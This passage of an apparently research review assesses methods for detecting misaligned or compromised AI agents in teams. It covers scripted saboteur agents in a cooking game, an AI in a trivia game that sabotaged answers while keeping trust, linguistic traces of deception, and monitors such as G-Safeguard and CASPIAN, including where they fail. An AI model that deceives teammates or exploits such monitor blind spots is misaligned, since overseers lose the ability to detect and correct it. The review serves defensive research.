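| Episodes where a teammate named Player 2 | – | 90% | 88% | 97% |
| Episodes with a name and a diagnosis in one message | – | 61% | 54% | 31% |
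| Episodes with a name, a diagnosis and an instruction in one message | – | 12% | 20% | 13% |

Teams noticed the Disruptor last, and it reduced their output the most. After correction for multiple tests, the reduction was statistically significant in all three kitchens for the Disruptor, in one for the Reneger, and in none for the Misallocator.

The Disruptor also has the highest naming rate and the lowest diagnosis rate. Its teammates could see that tomato slices were missing, but the cause was an item that Player 2 had put in the wrong place several steps earlier. In 64 of the 90 episodes, they made a request such as "Player 2, bring the tomato slice to the board now" at least twice without adding any information. The Reneger was easier to diagnose because its teammates could compare its latest promise with the state of the kitchen. In almost half of the messages that tried to correct the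 Reneger's effects, the speaker took on the job instead of asking Player 2 to do it.

Heo and colleagues argue that teams recover when a single message identifies both who is responsible and what has gone wrong. Their averages give this some support. Calculations from those averages show that teams with a Reneger served about 4.8 soups if they named it without saying what was wrong, and 6.4 if they did both. For the other two types, the difference is only about half a soup. But the researchers didn't control which teams made a diagnosis, so some episodes may have had problems that were easier to describe and also easier to work around.

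The naming rates are less impressive than they look. The prompt instructed agents to address one specific player by name when they spoke up about a problem, and each of Player 2's teammates had three players to choose from. If the teammates sent five such messages in total and picked a player at random each time, at least one would go to Player 2 in 87 percent of episodes. The coders counted only messages that directed a correction at Player 2, but a message about a stalled kitchen is likely to direct a correction at whichever player it names. They coded only teams with a misaligned member, so there is no rate from healthy teams for comparison.

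The repeated requests may be more useful for monitoring, since a program can count them without knowing where the tomatoes went. But the count would have the same weakness as in the drone task, where crews repeated themselves to the ACT-R pilot because it didn't understand them. The researchers didn't calculate DET, entropy or any other flow metric on these episodes.

### The cost of vigilance

The Disruptor's teammates rarely identified the cause of the trouble, so in half of the episodes the researchers used a stronger prompt that told agents to name the player responsible, describe the problem and give an instruction to fix it. The table shows the average number of soups under each prompt.

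| | Ordinary prompt | Stronger prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy team | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Reneger | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Misallocator | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Disruptor | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The stronger prompt helped against the Disruptor but reduced healthy teams' output by 37.5 percent. According to Heo and colleagues, the agents in healthy teams treated ordinary delays as someone's fault. Each accusation interrupted both the player who wrote it and the player who had to respond, although most of the delays would have resolved themselves.

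By these figures, vigilance gains 2.1 soups when there is a Disruptor and loses 3 when nobody is misaligned. If p is the share of teams with a Disruptor and the rest are healthy, the two effects balance when

2.1p = 3(1 − p)

or p = 0.59. The stronger prompt would therefore raise average output only if more than 59 percent of teams had a Disruptor.

Even that may be too favourable, because the gain depends on which of the paper's averages one uses. Under the ordinary prompt, the Disruptor's teams served an average of 2.7 soups in this comparison's 30 pairs of episodes, but 4.7 in the larger set of 90. If 4.7 is the better estimate, the 4.8 under the stronger prompt is hardly an improvement. Healthy teams do much worse under the stronger prompt whichever average one uses, falling from 8.0 or 7.4 soups to 5.0.

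The stronger prompt also listed repeated role takeover, mismatches between chat and action, and inefficient placement of items as possible causes for the agents to consider. These are the three kinds of misbehavior the researchers had built in, so the agents had a hint that real teams wouldn't have.

A separate program could monitor the logs without interrupting anyone, which could avoid much of this burden. It would still have to interrupt the team to raise an alarm. The researchers suggest basing such alarms on slow changes in the team's stocks and output, where the Disruptor's effects accumulate.

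The order of difficulty was the same with other models. With two other sizes of GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, teams again noticed the Disruptor last and served the fewest soups with it. In a small pilot with 15 episodes per position, teammates needed 72 to 77 actions to notice the Disruptor when it was Player 1 or 2, but 138 when it was Player 3 and 118 when it was Player 4, apparently because they blamed players earlier in the process.

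The experiment is a limited model of a hidden goal. The misbehavior was scripted and didn't change when teammates complained. It was also there from the start, so a metric that compares a team with its own past would have had no period without misbehavior to learn from. An agent that turned against its team later, or stopped when someone grew suspicious, might produce a different pattern. The Reneger and the Misallocator also had instructions to keep their messages to 40 characters, so a program trained on these chats might learn to recognise short messages instead of misaligned agents. The teams included no people, so the results don't show how a human navigator would react to the same behavior.

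### Betrayal in Diplomacy

Studies of people can show whether someone's messages change when they choose to betray a partner and no script tells them how. The board game Diplomacy suits this question well. Seven players play European powers before the First World War, negotiate in private, and then submit their moves simultaneously. There are no dice, so players need allies. Researchers can also see from the moves who helped or attacked whom, regardless of what the players wrote.

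Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, analysed 145,000 messages from 249 online games. They looked for friendships in which two players repeatedly supported each other until one attacked the other, and matched each with a friendship of similar length that lasted. They used only messages sent before the last friendly act, so that the players still appeared to be friends.

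Players who later betrayed a friend were more positive than players in lasting friendships. They used fewer words about future plans than their victims did, perhaps because they knew the partnership would end. In friendships that ended in betrayal, the two players also sent unequal numbers of messages, which a program could detect from the flow of messages alone.

These differences were real on average but of little use for prediction. A classifier that used the language of both players correctly labelled 57 percent of game seasons as belonging to a doomed or a lasting friendship, compared with 52 percent by chance, or about 69 more correct labels over the 1,375 seasons in the test. Feature selection left the number of messages out of the final classifier. The researchers point out that the classifier did better than the victims, who failed to see the betrayal coming, but the researchers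 had selected cases in which the victim was still cooperating.

Predicting when a betrayal would happen was harder. The researchers trained a second classifier to pick out the last season before the final friendly act, which made up 14 percent of the seasons. They measured its success by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

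The classifier scored 0.31, slightly better than the score of about 0.25 for a program that flagged every season. That program would have a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 1. Of the classifier's false alarms, 39 percent were near misses, falling within two seasons of the last friendly act.

The pattern in politeness shows why a fixed threshold would be risky. Over a whole friendship, the future betrayer tended to be slightly more polite than the victim, but as the attack approached, the betrayer became less polite and the victim more so. An alarm for excessive politeness would have flagged the victim just before the betrayal.

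A later study of Diplomacy, *It Takes Two to Negotiate* (2023), found that pronouns were important markers of a player's trustworthiness, but warned that people can use such cues to deceive. Its models predicted the consequences of players' exchanges better when they included the changing relationships between players. This fits the earlier finding that an imbalance between two players can be more informative than either player's messages alone.

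### Insiders at work

Diplomacy players know that betrayal is part of the game. An office is closer to a drone crew, because people normally assume that their colleagues are on the same side. *Detecting Insider Threats Through Language Change* (Taylor et al., 2013) describes an experiment in which 54 psychology students spent six hours on a simulated police investigation. They worked in teams of four, and each had access to different databases, so they needed to exchange information, which they did by email. After the first of four periods, the researchers secretly offered 14 of them £20 per task to pass information to an outsider without raising suspicion, and all 14 agreed.

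The insiders wrote roughly as many words as their colleagues, so the volume of text didn't reveal them. After recruitment, they used more personal pronouns, especially "I" and "you", and more words associated with reasoning and doubt, such as "should" and "maybe". The researchers had also expected more negative emotion, but the difference was clear only in the first period after recruitment, and the overall difference could easily have been due to chance.

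The researchers also measured language style matching, or how similarly two people use common function words such as articles and prepositions. For each type of word, the score is

1 − |a − b| / (a + b + 0.0001)

where a and b are the percentages of the two people's words that belong to that type. If articles make up 6 percent of one person's words and 8 percent of the other's, the score is about 0.86. If they make up 4 and 8 percent, it is about 0.67. The researchers averaged the scores for nine types of function word.

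Matching declined for everyone as the investigation became harder, but faster between insiders and their colleagues. This is one of the few results suggesting that a secret goal can weaken coordination between team members even when they write just as much. The effect was small, with the difference in the rate of decline accounting for about 5 percent of the variation.

A statistical model using all the language measures from the three periods after recruitment correctly classified 50 of the 54 participants (92.6 percent). Labeling everyone loyal would have been correct for 40. But the model had 18 terms and was fitted to data with only 14 insiders, and the researchers tested it on the same people they used to build it. They acknowledge that this may have inflated its accuracy. The model would probably do worse on new people.

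The closest thing to a replication comes from the same simulation. In *Developing an 'Insider Language Index' as a composite measure*, Martlew, Ball and colleagues (2025) analysed interviews that investigators had held with the participants afterwards. Nine of the interviews were with insiders, who had an incentive to hide what they had done. "I" made up 9.1 percent of the insiders' words, compared with 5.3 percent for the other participants.

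Separating the insiders' answers by the part of the day they described weakens this evidence. The insiders used "I" about twice as often as the others when describing the first part, which came before anyone had recruited them (10.3 percent against 5.2 percent). When describing the second part, in which they began working for the outsider, they used it slightly less than the others. Perhaps the strain of deceiving an interviewer also affected their answers about innocent events, or perhaps these nine people just said "I" more often. Words associated with reasoning fit the theory better, because the two groups showed no reliable difference for the first part and a clear one for the other three.

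Martlew and colleagues then combined the three types of word into an index. The index differed most for the last part of the day. For the third part, the p-value was 0.019, above the threshold of 0.0125 they had set to allow for multiple tests. They built and tested the index on the same interviews, so it still needs to be tested on different people in a different workplace.

*Sorting Insiders from Co-workers* used a six-hour simulation of the same kind. Its method is to question people remotely by text, rather than wait for signs of strain to appear in ordinary work, on the theory that hiding insider activity is mentally demanding.

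### Does deception strain an AI agent?

The theory behind the insider studies is that deception takes effort. An insider has to do two jobs, remember what colleagues believe, and avoid saying anything that reveals the secret. This leaves less attention for the team, so the insider's coordination with it should suffer.

Even among people, deception doesn't always make conversations less coordinated. For *Conversing with a devil's advocate*, Duran and Fusaroli (2017) recorded 46 pairs of students in two eight-minute conversations each. In one conversation, the researchers secretly asked one student to argue against their own view. The longest sequence of speech rates that the two speakers shared was about 40 percent longer when one of them was deceiving the other (35.3 against 24.9 time steps). When the partners appeared to disagree, their head movements were also more closely matched during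 deception. DET, calculated here from speech rates, did not differ reliably between honest and deceptive conversations.

The researchers suggest that deceivers pay closer attention to their partners because they want to be believed. If so, a deceptive teammate could look unusually well coordinated. Unlike an insider, the students only had to defend an opinion and had no second job to do. Still, the two studies found opposite effects, so a monitor couldn't rely on either a rise or a fall in coordination as a sign of deception.

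How much strain a hidden goal puts on an AI agent depends on how the agent works. The ACT-R pilot couldn't read and fly at the same time, so a secret task that needed the same central processor would have delayed its replies. A language model can write "3,100" as easily as "2,500". It may reason longer before replying if it has to keep two plans consistent, but its response time also depends on the length of the conversation and the load on the computers running it.

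Hidden goals can leave slight traces even in fluent messages. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 150 games of Werewolf played in Chinese by 12 language models. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves, who know each other and try to eliminate the villagers without being found out. Ordinary wolves used more words of both certainty and uncertainty than ordinary villagers, but the differences were tiny, with roughly one extra certainty word in every 1,350 words. Wolves also seemed to use more emotional words, but this difference disappeared when the researchers removed one word, the Chinese for "too", from their list.

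Whole messages revealed more than word counts did. Human raters who didn't know the players' roles found that wolves explained themselves more defensively and tried harder to appear trustworthy. Five language models identified the speaker's side from a single message with 61 to 70 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent by chance.

These results concern roles rather than lies, since wolves can tell the truth and villagers can be mistaken. Wolves also know things that villagers don't. In the same data, a simple classifier separated villagers from loyal players with special roles with about 90 percent accuracy, although neither group was on the wolves' side. A program that learned to recognise a misaligned pilot might likewise be responding to a harmless difference in what the pilot knows or has to talk about.

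Other studies of language models also find weak traces. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) used a language model to find the hidden killers in transcripts of Mafia, a game much like Werewolf. The model did better than chance on games between AI agents, but worse than it did on games between people. The researchers conclude that the AI agents were better deceivers, but add that the agents' longer transcripts may have confused the model. *RogueAI* (2026) compared 2,269 Italian answers from truthful and deceptive agents and reports that features such as length, hedging and questions form a "linguistic signature" of deception. Its statistical tests treat answers from the same conversation as independent, so the researchers present the results only as indicative.

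In all three studies, the game or experiment assigned the deceptive agents their role, and some of the difference in wording may come from the role itself. A model playing a wolf may write as it thinks a wolf would, whereas an agent with a goal of its own has no such role to perform.

The Disruptor in the kitchen is an extreme case of an agent without the strain of keeping up a deception. Its secret instructions went only to the copy of the model that chose its actions, while the copy that wrote its messages had the same instructions as its loyal teammates. A detector could find the Disruptor only from the misplaced ingredients, the shortage of soup, and its teammates' repeated requests for tomatoes.

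## How well do detectors work on teams with AI agents today?

Team metrics reduce a long record to a few numbers, which can discard evidence like the misplaced ingredients in the kitchen experiment. Newer detectors keep more of the record. Some give the team's log to a language model and ask it whether a member is working against the others. Others treat the team as a network and look for the agent whose messages don't fit with the rest. Most of these detectors come from security research, so the culprit is usually an agent that an attacker has taken over, like a hijacked drone pilot, rather than a misaligned agent.

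### A language model as observer

*Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) tested a language model as an observer of teams with three people and one AI assistant, using records from *Learning to Lie* (2025). In that experiment, 25 teams each played 25 rounds of a trivia game. In each round, the players picked answers, discussed them by chat, and decided how much influence to give each team member. The AI suggested an answer but never wrote in the chat.

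The AI was helpful for the first ten rounds. In the other fifteen, it tried to lower the team's score but sometimes gave good advice to keep the players' trust. It planned its attacks with a cognitive model in 12 teams and a machine-learning model in 13. Across the 25 teams, it attacked in 260 of the 375 later rounds.

Musaffar and colleagues converted the rounds into structured text and asked several OpenAI models whether the AI was malicious. They used 50 windows of ten rounds and 100 windows of five rounds, half of them from the harmful period, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

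| Rounds in window | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | o3 | 82.0% |
| 10 | GPT-4.1 | 81.2% |
| 10 | GPT-4.1 mini | 69.4% |
| 10 | GPT-4o | 51.2% |
| 5 | o3 | 82.4% |
| 5 | GPT-4.1 | 79.4% |
| 5 | GPT-4.1 mini, without written reasoning | 50.0% |
| 5 | The same model after tuning | 82.6% |

The paper reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 80.4 to 83.6 percent for o3's accuracy on ten-round windows, which is too narrow for a test of 50 windows. The interval probably describes variation between repeated runs on the same windows. For new teams, 41 correct answers out of 50 would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 69 to 90 percent. The researchers also split the windows at random, so the same team could appear in both the training and test data, which may have inflated the tuned model's result.

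Every untuned model labeled every round benign when it judged rounds one at a time. This was correct for the 365 benign rounds out of 625 but missed every attack. The researchers then tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 50 single rounds from three teams and tested it on the other 22 teams. It caught every attack but wrongly flagged 17.8 percent of the benign rounds. To reduce false alarms, they tried waiting for several suspicious rounds before calling the AI malicious. Accuracy peaked at about 78 percent with a threshold of three suspicious rounds, but they found this threshold by comparing results on the test data.

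Musaffar and colleagues attribute the untuned models' failure to a "benign bias", similar to language models' tendency to agree with people. A simpler explanation is that one wrong answer is weak evidence of sabotage, since an honest AI also gets trivia questions wrong, so calling a single round normal may be reasonable. The prompt also reminded the models that honest AIs make mistakes and warned that people may be too quick to distrust an AI.

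### What the observer could see

It is unclear whether the observer knew the correct answers. According to the paper, the researchers withheld them, but the paper's description of the data and its published prompt both include the correct option for each round.

If the observer had the answers, its perfect recall is less impressive. The prompt defines malicious behavior as deliberately giving wrong answers, so a one-line rule that flagged any AI suggestion that differed from the correct option would also catch every attack. Its false positives would be the honest AI's mistakes, and 17.8 percent is a plausible error rate for trivia. The paper says that simple rules can't easily identify the behavior, but doesn't report a result for this rule.

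The results for longer windows suggest the opposite. If the honest AI is wrong in 17.8 percent of rounds and the harmful one in 69 percent (260 of 375), and the errors are independent, then flagging every ten-round window with at least five wrong suggestions would be correct about 96 percent of the time. The best model was correct 82 percent of the time, so either the models didn't have the correct answers or they used them poorly.

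Time is another possible confound, because the harmful rounds always came after the helpful ones. By round 20, players may be tired, write less, or have settled on whom to trust. A model could respond to these changes instead of the AI's behavior, and a tuned model could learn to recognise late rounds. To rule this out, researchers would need teams whose AI stayed helpful for all 25 rounds. They could partly check it with the existing data, because the AI did not attack in 115 of the later rounds. If the tuned model flagged these rounds much more often than the first ten, that would suggest it was partly detecting how late the round was.

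The researchers also describe the signal as strictly non-verbal, which is true of the AI, but the observer received the players' chat, where someone might complain about the AI's last suggestion. A real monitoring program should use such complaints, but without a test that leaves out the chat, we can't tell how much the models relied on them.

The researchers repeated the ten-round test without question difficulty or the players' influence allocations. Three of the four models improved, with GPT-4o rising clearly above chance, but o3 got worse. The improvements are surprising because the allocations are the most direct record of how much the players trusted the AI.

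The experiment doesn't test attribution, because the prompt told the observer which team member to judge. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so a current model might do better.

### A detector that learns from known attackers

In a team of many AI agents, a detector also has to identify which agent is responsible. One approach represents the team as a graph, with each agent as a node and the messages between agents as edges.

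Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, introduced a supervised detector of this kind, meaning that it learns from examples in which the attackers are known. After each round of conversation, it works as follows:

1. A text-embedding model turns each agent's messages into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. These numbers describe the node. The program does the same for the messages sent along each edge.
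2. A graph neural network updates each agent's numbers by combining them with those of the agents that send it messages. After several updates, an agent's numbers also reflect what more distant agents have written.
3. A classifier turns the result into a score, s, and then into a probability that the agent is under attack: p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, and a score of 2 gives 88 percent.
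4. The program removes the outgoing edges of high-risk agents, so that others no longer receive their messages.

To create training data, Wang and colleagues assigned some agents to spread misinformation and labelled them as attackers. They also tested attacks through an agent's tools and memory.

The main measure of G-Safeguard's success was the share of agents that gave malicious or incorrect answers. In one test, a chain of GPT-4o mini agents answered common-sense questions. The share was 29 percent before the agents exchanged messages. After three rounds with attackers, it was 46 percent without G-Safeguard and 27.5 percent with it. The detector stopped the misinformation from spreading, but the agents still made roughly as many mistakes as at the start.

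After training on teams of eight, G-Safeguard also reduced the share of bad answers in a team of 65 from 51 to 12 percent. Its accuracy at identifying attackers mostly stayed above 75 percent when the agents used other language models.

### A detector that learns from normal conversations

An operator who has never seen a misaligned agent has no labelled examples to train a detector on. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed an unsupervised detector that trains only on normal conversations.

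It also turns each agent's response into numbers, then combines these with the average for the agent's neighbours and the average for the whole team. To create artificial attackers, it picks some agents at random and adds noise to their numbers. Training makes normal agents more similar to each other and less similar to the corrupted ones. The detector then scores each agent by how little it resembles the team:

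score = −(average similarity to all agents in the team, including itself)

For example, suppose three loyal agents have a similarity of 0.9 with one another and 0.2 with a fourth agent. Each loyal agent scores −(1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2)/4, or −0.75. The fourth scores −(1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4, or −0.4, which is higher and therefore more suspicious.

In the tests by Miao and colleagues, BlindGuard's area under the curve ranged from 60 to 94 percent, depending on the attack and the shape of the team. G-Safeguard, trained on labelled attacks, scored 94 to 100 percent. When the researchers trained both detectors for false instructions and tested them on false memories, G-Safeguard fell to between 60 and 64 percent, while BlindGuard scored 73 to 79 percent. Labels therefore helped a lot against familiar attacks but not against a new one. This matters for detecting misaligned agents because nobody can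 label every way a hidden goal might show.

Each team in BlindGuard's tests had exactly three compromised agents, and the detector always flagged the three agents with the highest scores. Real operators don't know how many agents are compromised. In a healthy team, this rule would flag three loyal agents.

It also assumes that loyal agents resemble each other. That is reasonable when they all answer the same question, but in a drone crew, the navigator writes about waypoints and the photographer about camera settings, so a loyal photographer could easily look different from the rest of the crew.

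### Specialised roles and honest errors

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detectors on teams of AI agents in which a planner, an observer, a clue solver and an item manager work through simulated escape rooms. The program that creates each room has the right answers, so it can label every action automatically. About 20 percent of the 17,180 actions in the detection test were wrong, all of them honest mistakes.

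BlindGuard had an area under the curve of 42 percent, which is worse than guessing. The supervised version of G-Safeguard scored 83 percent after training on labelled errors. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning program, scored 88 percent using the duration of each model call, the length of the text, and an embedding of the team's messages so far. A detector doesn't need a graph to do well. But the researchers split individual actions at random between training and test data, so both could include actions from the same escape room. This may have made the supervised detectors look better than they are.

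Language models acting as judges scored between 54 and 60 percent without examples and between 57 and 63 percent with six. They cost roughly 100 times as much to run as the conventional detectors.

Because the errors were honest, success here is not evidence that a detector can recognise a hidden goal.

In the same test, when several actions in a puzzle failed, G-Safeguard detected only 17 percent of the first failures but 68 percent of the last ones. An early mistake may look plausible until another agent relies on it, so the detector may flag the agent that received bad information instead of the one that supplied it. *INFA-Guard* (2026), a newer graph-based detector, tries to solve this problem by classifying attackers separately from the agents they have infected.

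### Agents that don't take turns

G-Safeguard and BlindGuard assume that agents work in rounds, but in many practical systems each agent starts when it has a task and the information it needs. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of team, using attacks designed to look like ordinary messages, tool outputs or memories. The table gives the range across five sets of tests.

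| Detector | Recall, in rounds | False positive rate, in rounds | Recall, without rounds | False positive rate, without rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 78–82% | 20–26% | 49–55% | 45–50% |
| BlindGuard | 59–63% | 30–35% | 37–42% | 52–56% |
| AcMAS | 93–95% | 4–6% | 92–94% | 5–7% |

When agents didn't communicate in fixed rounds, G-Safeguard flagged compromised agents hardly more often than loyal ones, and BlindGuard flagged loyal agents more often than compromised ones. Drone crews don't have fixed rounds either, so neither detector would be a safe choice for them without further work.

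AcMAS, the detector that Xu and colleagues propose, monitors an agent's activations (the numbers a language model computes internally as it writes) rather than the team's communication. It measures how far the activations are from their average in normal runs. This requires access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models usually don't give. Xu and colleagues also ran the comparison themselves, so an independent test would be useful.

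Another approach is to question the agents. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) combine behavior monitoring with questionnaires that draw on the HEXACO personality model and the Reid interrogation technique. They report high detection accuracy for six types of malicious agent across six datasets, and better results with HEXACO than with two other personality models. Unlike the team metrics, questioning interrupts the team and alerts the agent that someone is checking on it.

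*SAIGuard* (2026) aims to act earlier by simulating the state of a team's communication. The paper compares the method with XG-Guard, a graph-based detector designed to explain its flags.

### Measures of influence

Some researchers have applied information theory to teams of language models, which brings their work closer to the research on drone crews. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes the start of a spreading attack as a "structural reorganization", much as Grimm and colleagues describe a crew's response to trouble.

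After each turn, CASPIAN estimates transfer entropy, which is how much one agent's activity helps to predict another's beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. The program does this for four channels (messages, shared memory, tools, and the running of tasks) and combines the results into a matrix that shows who influences whom. It raises an alarm only if influence grows and the main routes of influence through the team become more closely linked. It also traces the attack back to the agent where it probably began, and it needs no labelled cases or normal runs.

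Venkatesh and colleagues report that CASPIAN detects attacks earlier and more accurately than graph-based detectors and language-model judges. But judging from their formulas, two of its alarm conditions may add little. The first requires the largest singular value of the influence matrix to grow. CASPIAN divides each influence in that matrix by the square root of the product of the sender's and receiver's totals. If these totals are the row and column sums, this scaling fixes the largest singular value at 1, apart from a tiny correction. The second condition measures how evenly influence is spread over the four channels, using the largest singular value for each. If those values are close to 1 for every active channel, two active channels score log 2 / log 4, or 0.5, which is exactly the threshold. Any team that both writes messages and uses tools would then meet this condition. The alarm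 may still work through its other conditions.

CASPIAN also looks for influence that spreads. A misaligned pilot that quietly flies to the wrong place doesn't need to influence its teammates, so CASPIAN may miss it.

*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) adapts transfer entropy to the meaning of messages. A language model predicts what one person will write next, first with another person's earlier messages and then without them. If the navigator's next word has a probability of 1/4 with the pilot's messages and 1/16 without them, the pilot's influence on that word is log₂[(1/4)/(1/16)], or 2 bits.

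Unlike mutual information, this measure has a direction. In 300 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity, the average influence was 1.70 bits per token (a word or part of a word) from the persuader to the other person and 0.05 bits in the opposite direction. The measure could help trace a change in a crew to the pilot. But a good navigator should also influence the pilot, so strong influence isn't a sign of misbehavior, and Goodall and colleagues did not test it as a sign of misbehavior.

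In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) measured coordination in groups of ten agents that guessed numbers without communicating. Their guesses had to add up to a hidden target, and the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl looked for synergy, meaning information that agents provide jointly but not individually. For example, if two agents each choose 0 or 1, you need both choices to know whether they match.

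Groups with ordinary instructions showed synergy over time but little coordination towards the target. When Riedl gave the agents different personas and told them to think about what the others might do, their contributions became more complementary. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which reviews this experiment, performance improved only when agents were both different from one another and well integrated. The measurements changed with the prompt even though none of the agents was misaligned.

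### Applying drone-crew metrics to language models

Language-model teams can produce a lot of text in very few messages. Ma and colleagues made 40,671 model calls over 5,200 escape-room runs, or about eight calls per run, with about 620 tokens per call. The drone crews, by contrast, sent roughly 100 short messages per mission. A 120-second window could cover a whole escape-room run or just a few calls, so counting turns would make more sense than counting seconds.

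Eight turns are too few to estimate entropy reliably. Their entropy can't exceed log₂ 8, or 3 bits, and one unusual turn would change the result a lot. Riedl warns that short records bias information measures upwards, which can suggest coordination where there is none. To limit this bias, Riedl sorted the guesses into two categories and used a corrected estimate of entropy.

Turn-taking also makes detection harder. If every agent writes to the same neighbours in every round, the record of who sent what to whom is the same each time, so DET is 100 percent and the entropy of the channels stays constant whether or not an agent is compromised. Without fixed rounds, the timing of messages varies, but partly because of queued tasks and busy servers.

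Normal behavior also changes during a conversation and depends on the model. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), word variety fell steadily from turn to turn in ordinary conversations between models, so an alarm that compared late turns with early ones could go off in a healthy team. In *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026), where agents were free to withhold their findings, Qwen agents reported 49 to 66 percent of their positive results and GPT agents reported 75 to 84 percent. Replacing a GPT agent with a Qwen agent could therefore look like the start of deliberate withholding.

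Pushing and pulling would need new baselines too. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) found that people ask more questions than language-model agents, which use more of their messages to describe their plans. Healthy AI agents might seem to push a lot and pull very little by the standards of drone crews.

Methods for coding messages may transfer from human teams to AI teams better than the thresholds do. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) adapts a 1950 scheme for human groups to sort messages into questions, disagreements, suggestions and acknowledgments. It then calculates the share of messages in the first three categories, which count as exploring alternatives. A team with three questions, one disagreement, two suggestions and four acknowledgments would score 0.6.

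### Comparing the methods

| Method | Labelled cases needed | Input | Names a member? | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DET and moving-window entropy | None, but a baseline from sound teams | Who writes to whom, and when | No | The formulas transfer, but normal values change |
| Language model as observer | None, or 50 for tuning | Chat, answers and trust | Not tested | Tested on one game |
| G-Safeguard | Known attackers | Message text and links between agents | Yes | Good for larger teams, poor for a new type of attack |
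| BlindGuard | None, but normal conversations | Message text and links between agents | Yes | Better for a new type of attack, worse than chance with specialised roles |
| AcMAS | Some, to set the threshold, plus normal runs | Internal activations | Yes | Needs normal runs from each new field |
| CASPIAN | None | Messages, memory, tools and task activity | Yes, the probable origin | Tested on several kinds of team |

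The graph-based detectors are better at naming a suspect, but they depend heavily on what the suspect writes. The AI in the trivia game wrote nothing, and the Disruptor's messages were innocent. In such cases, the useful text comes from the teammates, and a detector that looks for suspicious messages might flag the person who complains. Team metrics avoid this bias only because most of them don't name anyone.

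XGBoost did well on the escape rooms with simple data about time, length and text, and a developer could add DET or entropy as inputs. Comparing its accuracy with and without these inputs on teams it had never seen would show whether they add any information.

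## How many false alarms would there be?

The drone studies don't report a false positive rate, so they don't show how often a team metric would wrongly flag a loyal AI pilot. Grimm and colleagues calculated a 99 percent threshold within each failure, but it can't be used to estimate that rate. About four seconds of a seven-minute failure lie beyond the threshold, so it finds extreme values almost automatically, and the same calculation on seven minutes of routine flight would usually find them too.

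The results in *Measuring Real-Time Team Cognition During Team Training* and *Demonstration of a Method for Real-time Detection of Anomalies in Team Communication* don't help estimate the number of false alarms either, because they concern disturbances the researchers already knew about.

A monitoring program could instead set its threshold using routine flight, so that only 1 percent of normal seconds exceed it. A normal 40-minute mission has 2,400 seconds, so about 24 would still exceed the threshold. These seconds would come in bursts, because neighbouring entropy values are calculated from almost the same data. If a burst lasts 24 seconds on average, there would be about one false alarm per mission on average. If the bursts also occur at random, about 63 percent of normal missions would have at least one false alarm.

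### From an entropy difference to an alarm

The size of the entropy effect allows a rough estimate of how well entropy could separate failures from routine flight. In the ten-mission experiment, the partial eta squared was 0.066, which converts as follows:

f = √[0.066 / (1 − 0.066)] = 0.27

d = 2f = 0.53

area under the curve = Φ(d/√2) = 0.65

Here f is an intermediate value, and d is the difference between average entropy in routine flight and during agent failures, in standard deviations. Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The conversion assumes that entropy follows bell curves of equal width and that display failures fall halfway between routine flight and agent failures.

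An area of 65 percent means that an agent failure would have higher entropy than a random stretch of routine flight about two times in three. The training experiment's effect of 0.051 gives an area of 63 percent. An alarm with a d of 0.53 would catch about 13 percent of agent failures if its threshold were set to wrongly flag 5 percent of routine stretches, and about 4 percent if it were set to wrongly flag 1 percent.

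A program monitoring a real crew would probably do worse than even these figures suggest. The standard deviation in the calculation leaves out stable differences between crews and between layers, but these would affect a program that monitors an unfamiliar crew. Each entropy value is also an average over a whole failure whose start and end the researchers knew, and the value for a single two-minute window would fluctuate more. Finally, the failures were scripted to disrupt the crew, while a misaligned pilot may try to avoid disrupting it.

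### Rare misbehavior

The convoy system from 2008 separated its cases much better, with a sensitivity of 81 percent and a false positive rate of 22 percent. Suppose a detector of misaligned pilots worked equally well, and one mission in 1,000 had a misaligned pilot. Among 100,000 missions, 100 would be misaligned and the detector would flag 81 of them. It would also flag 21,978 of the 99,900 normal missions, so only about one alarm in 272 would be correct.

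The general formula is

positive predictive value = s·b / [s·b + f·(1 − b)]

where s is the sensitivity, b is the base rate and f is the false positive rate. The table applies it to other base rates, keeping the sensitivity at 81 percent.

| Misaligned missions | Correct alarms, with 22% false positives | False positive rate at which half the alarms are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 3.4 | 9% |
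| 1 in 100 | 1 in 28 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 272 | 0.08% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,717 | 0.008% |

Catching more of the misaligned pilots would hardly change this. At a base rate of one in 1,000, even if the detector caught all of them, only one alarm in 221 would be correct. Axelsson (1999) reached the same conclusion about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. In his example, a small network produces a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false positive rate must be as low as one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct.

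These calculations may make the convoy system look better than it is, because its false positive rate is for a single event. If a mission contains ten ordinary events and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or 92 percent.

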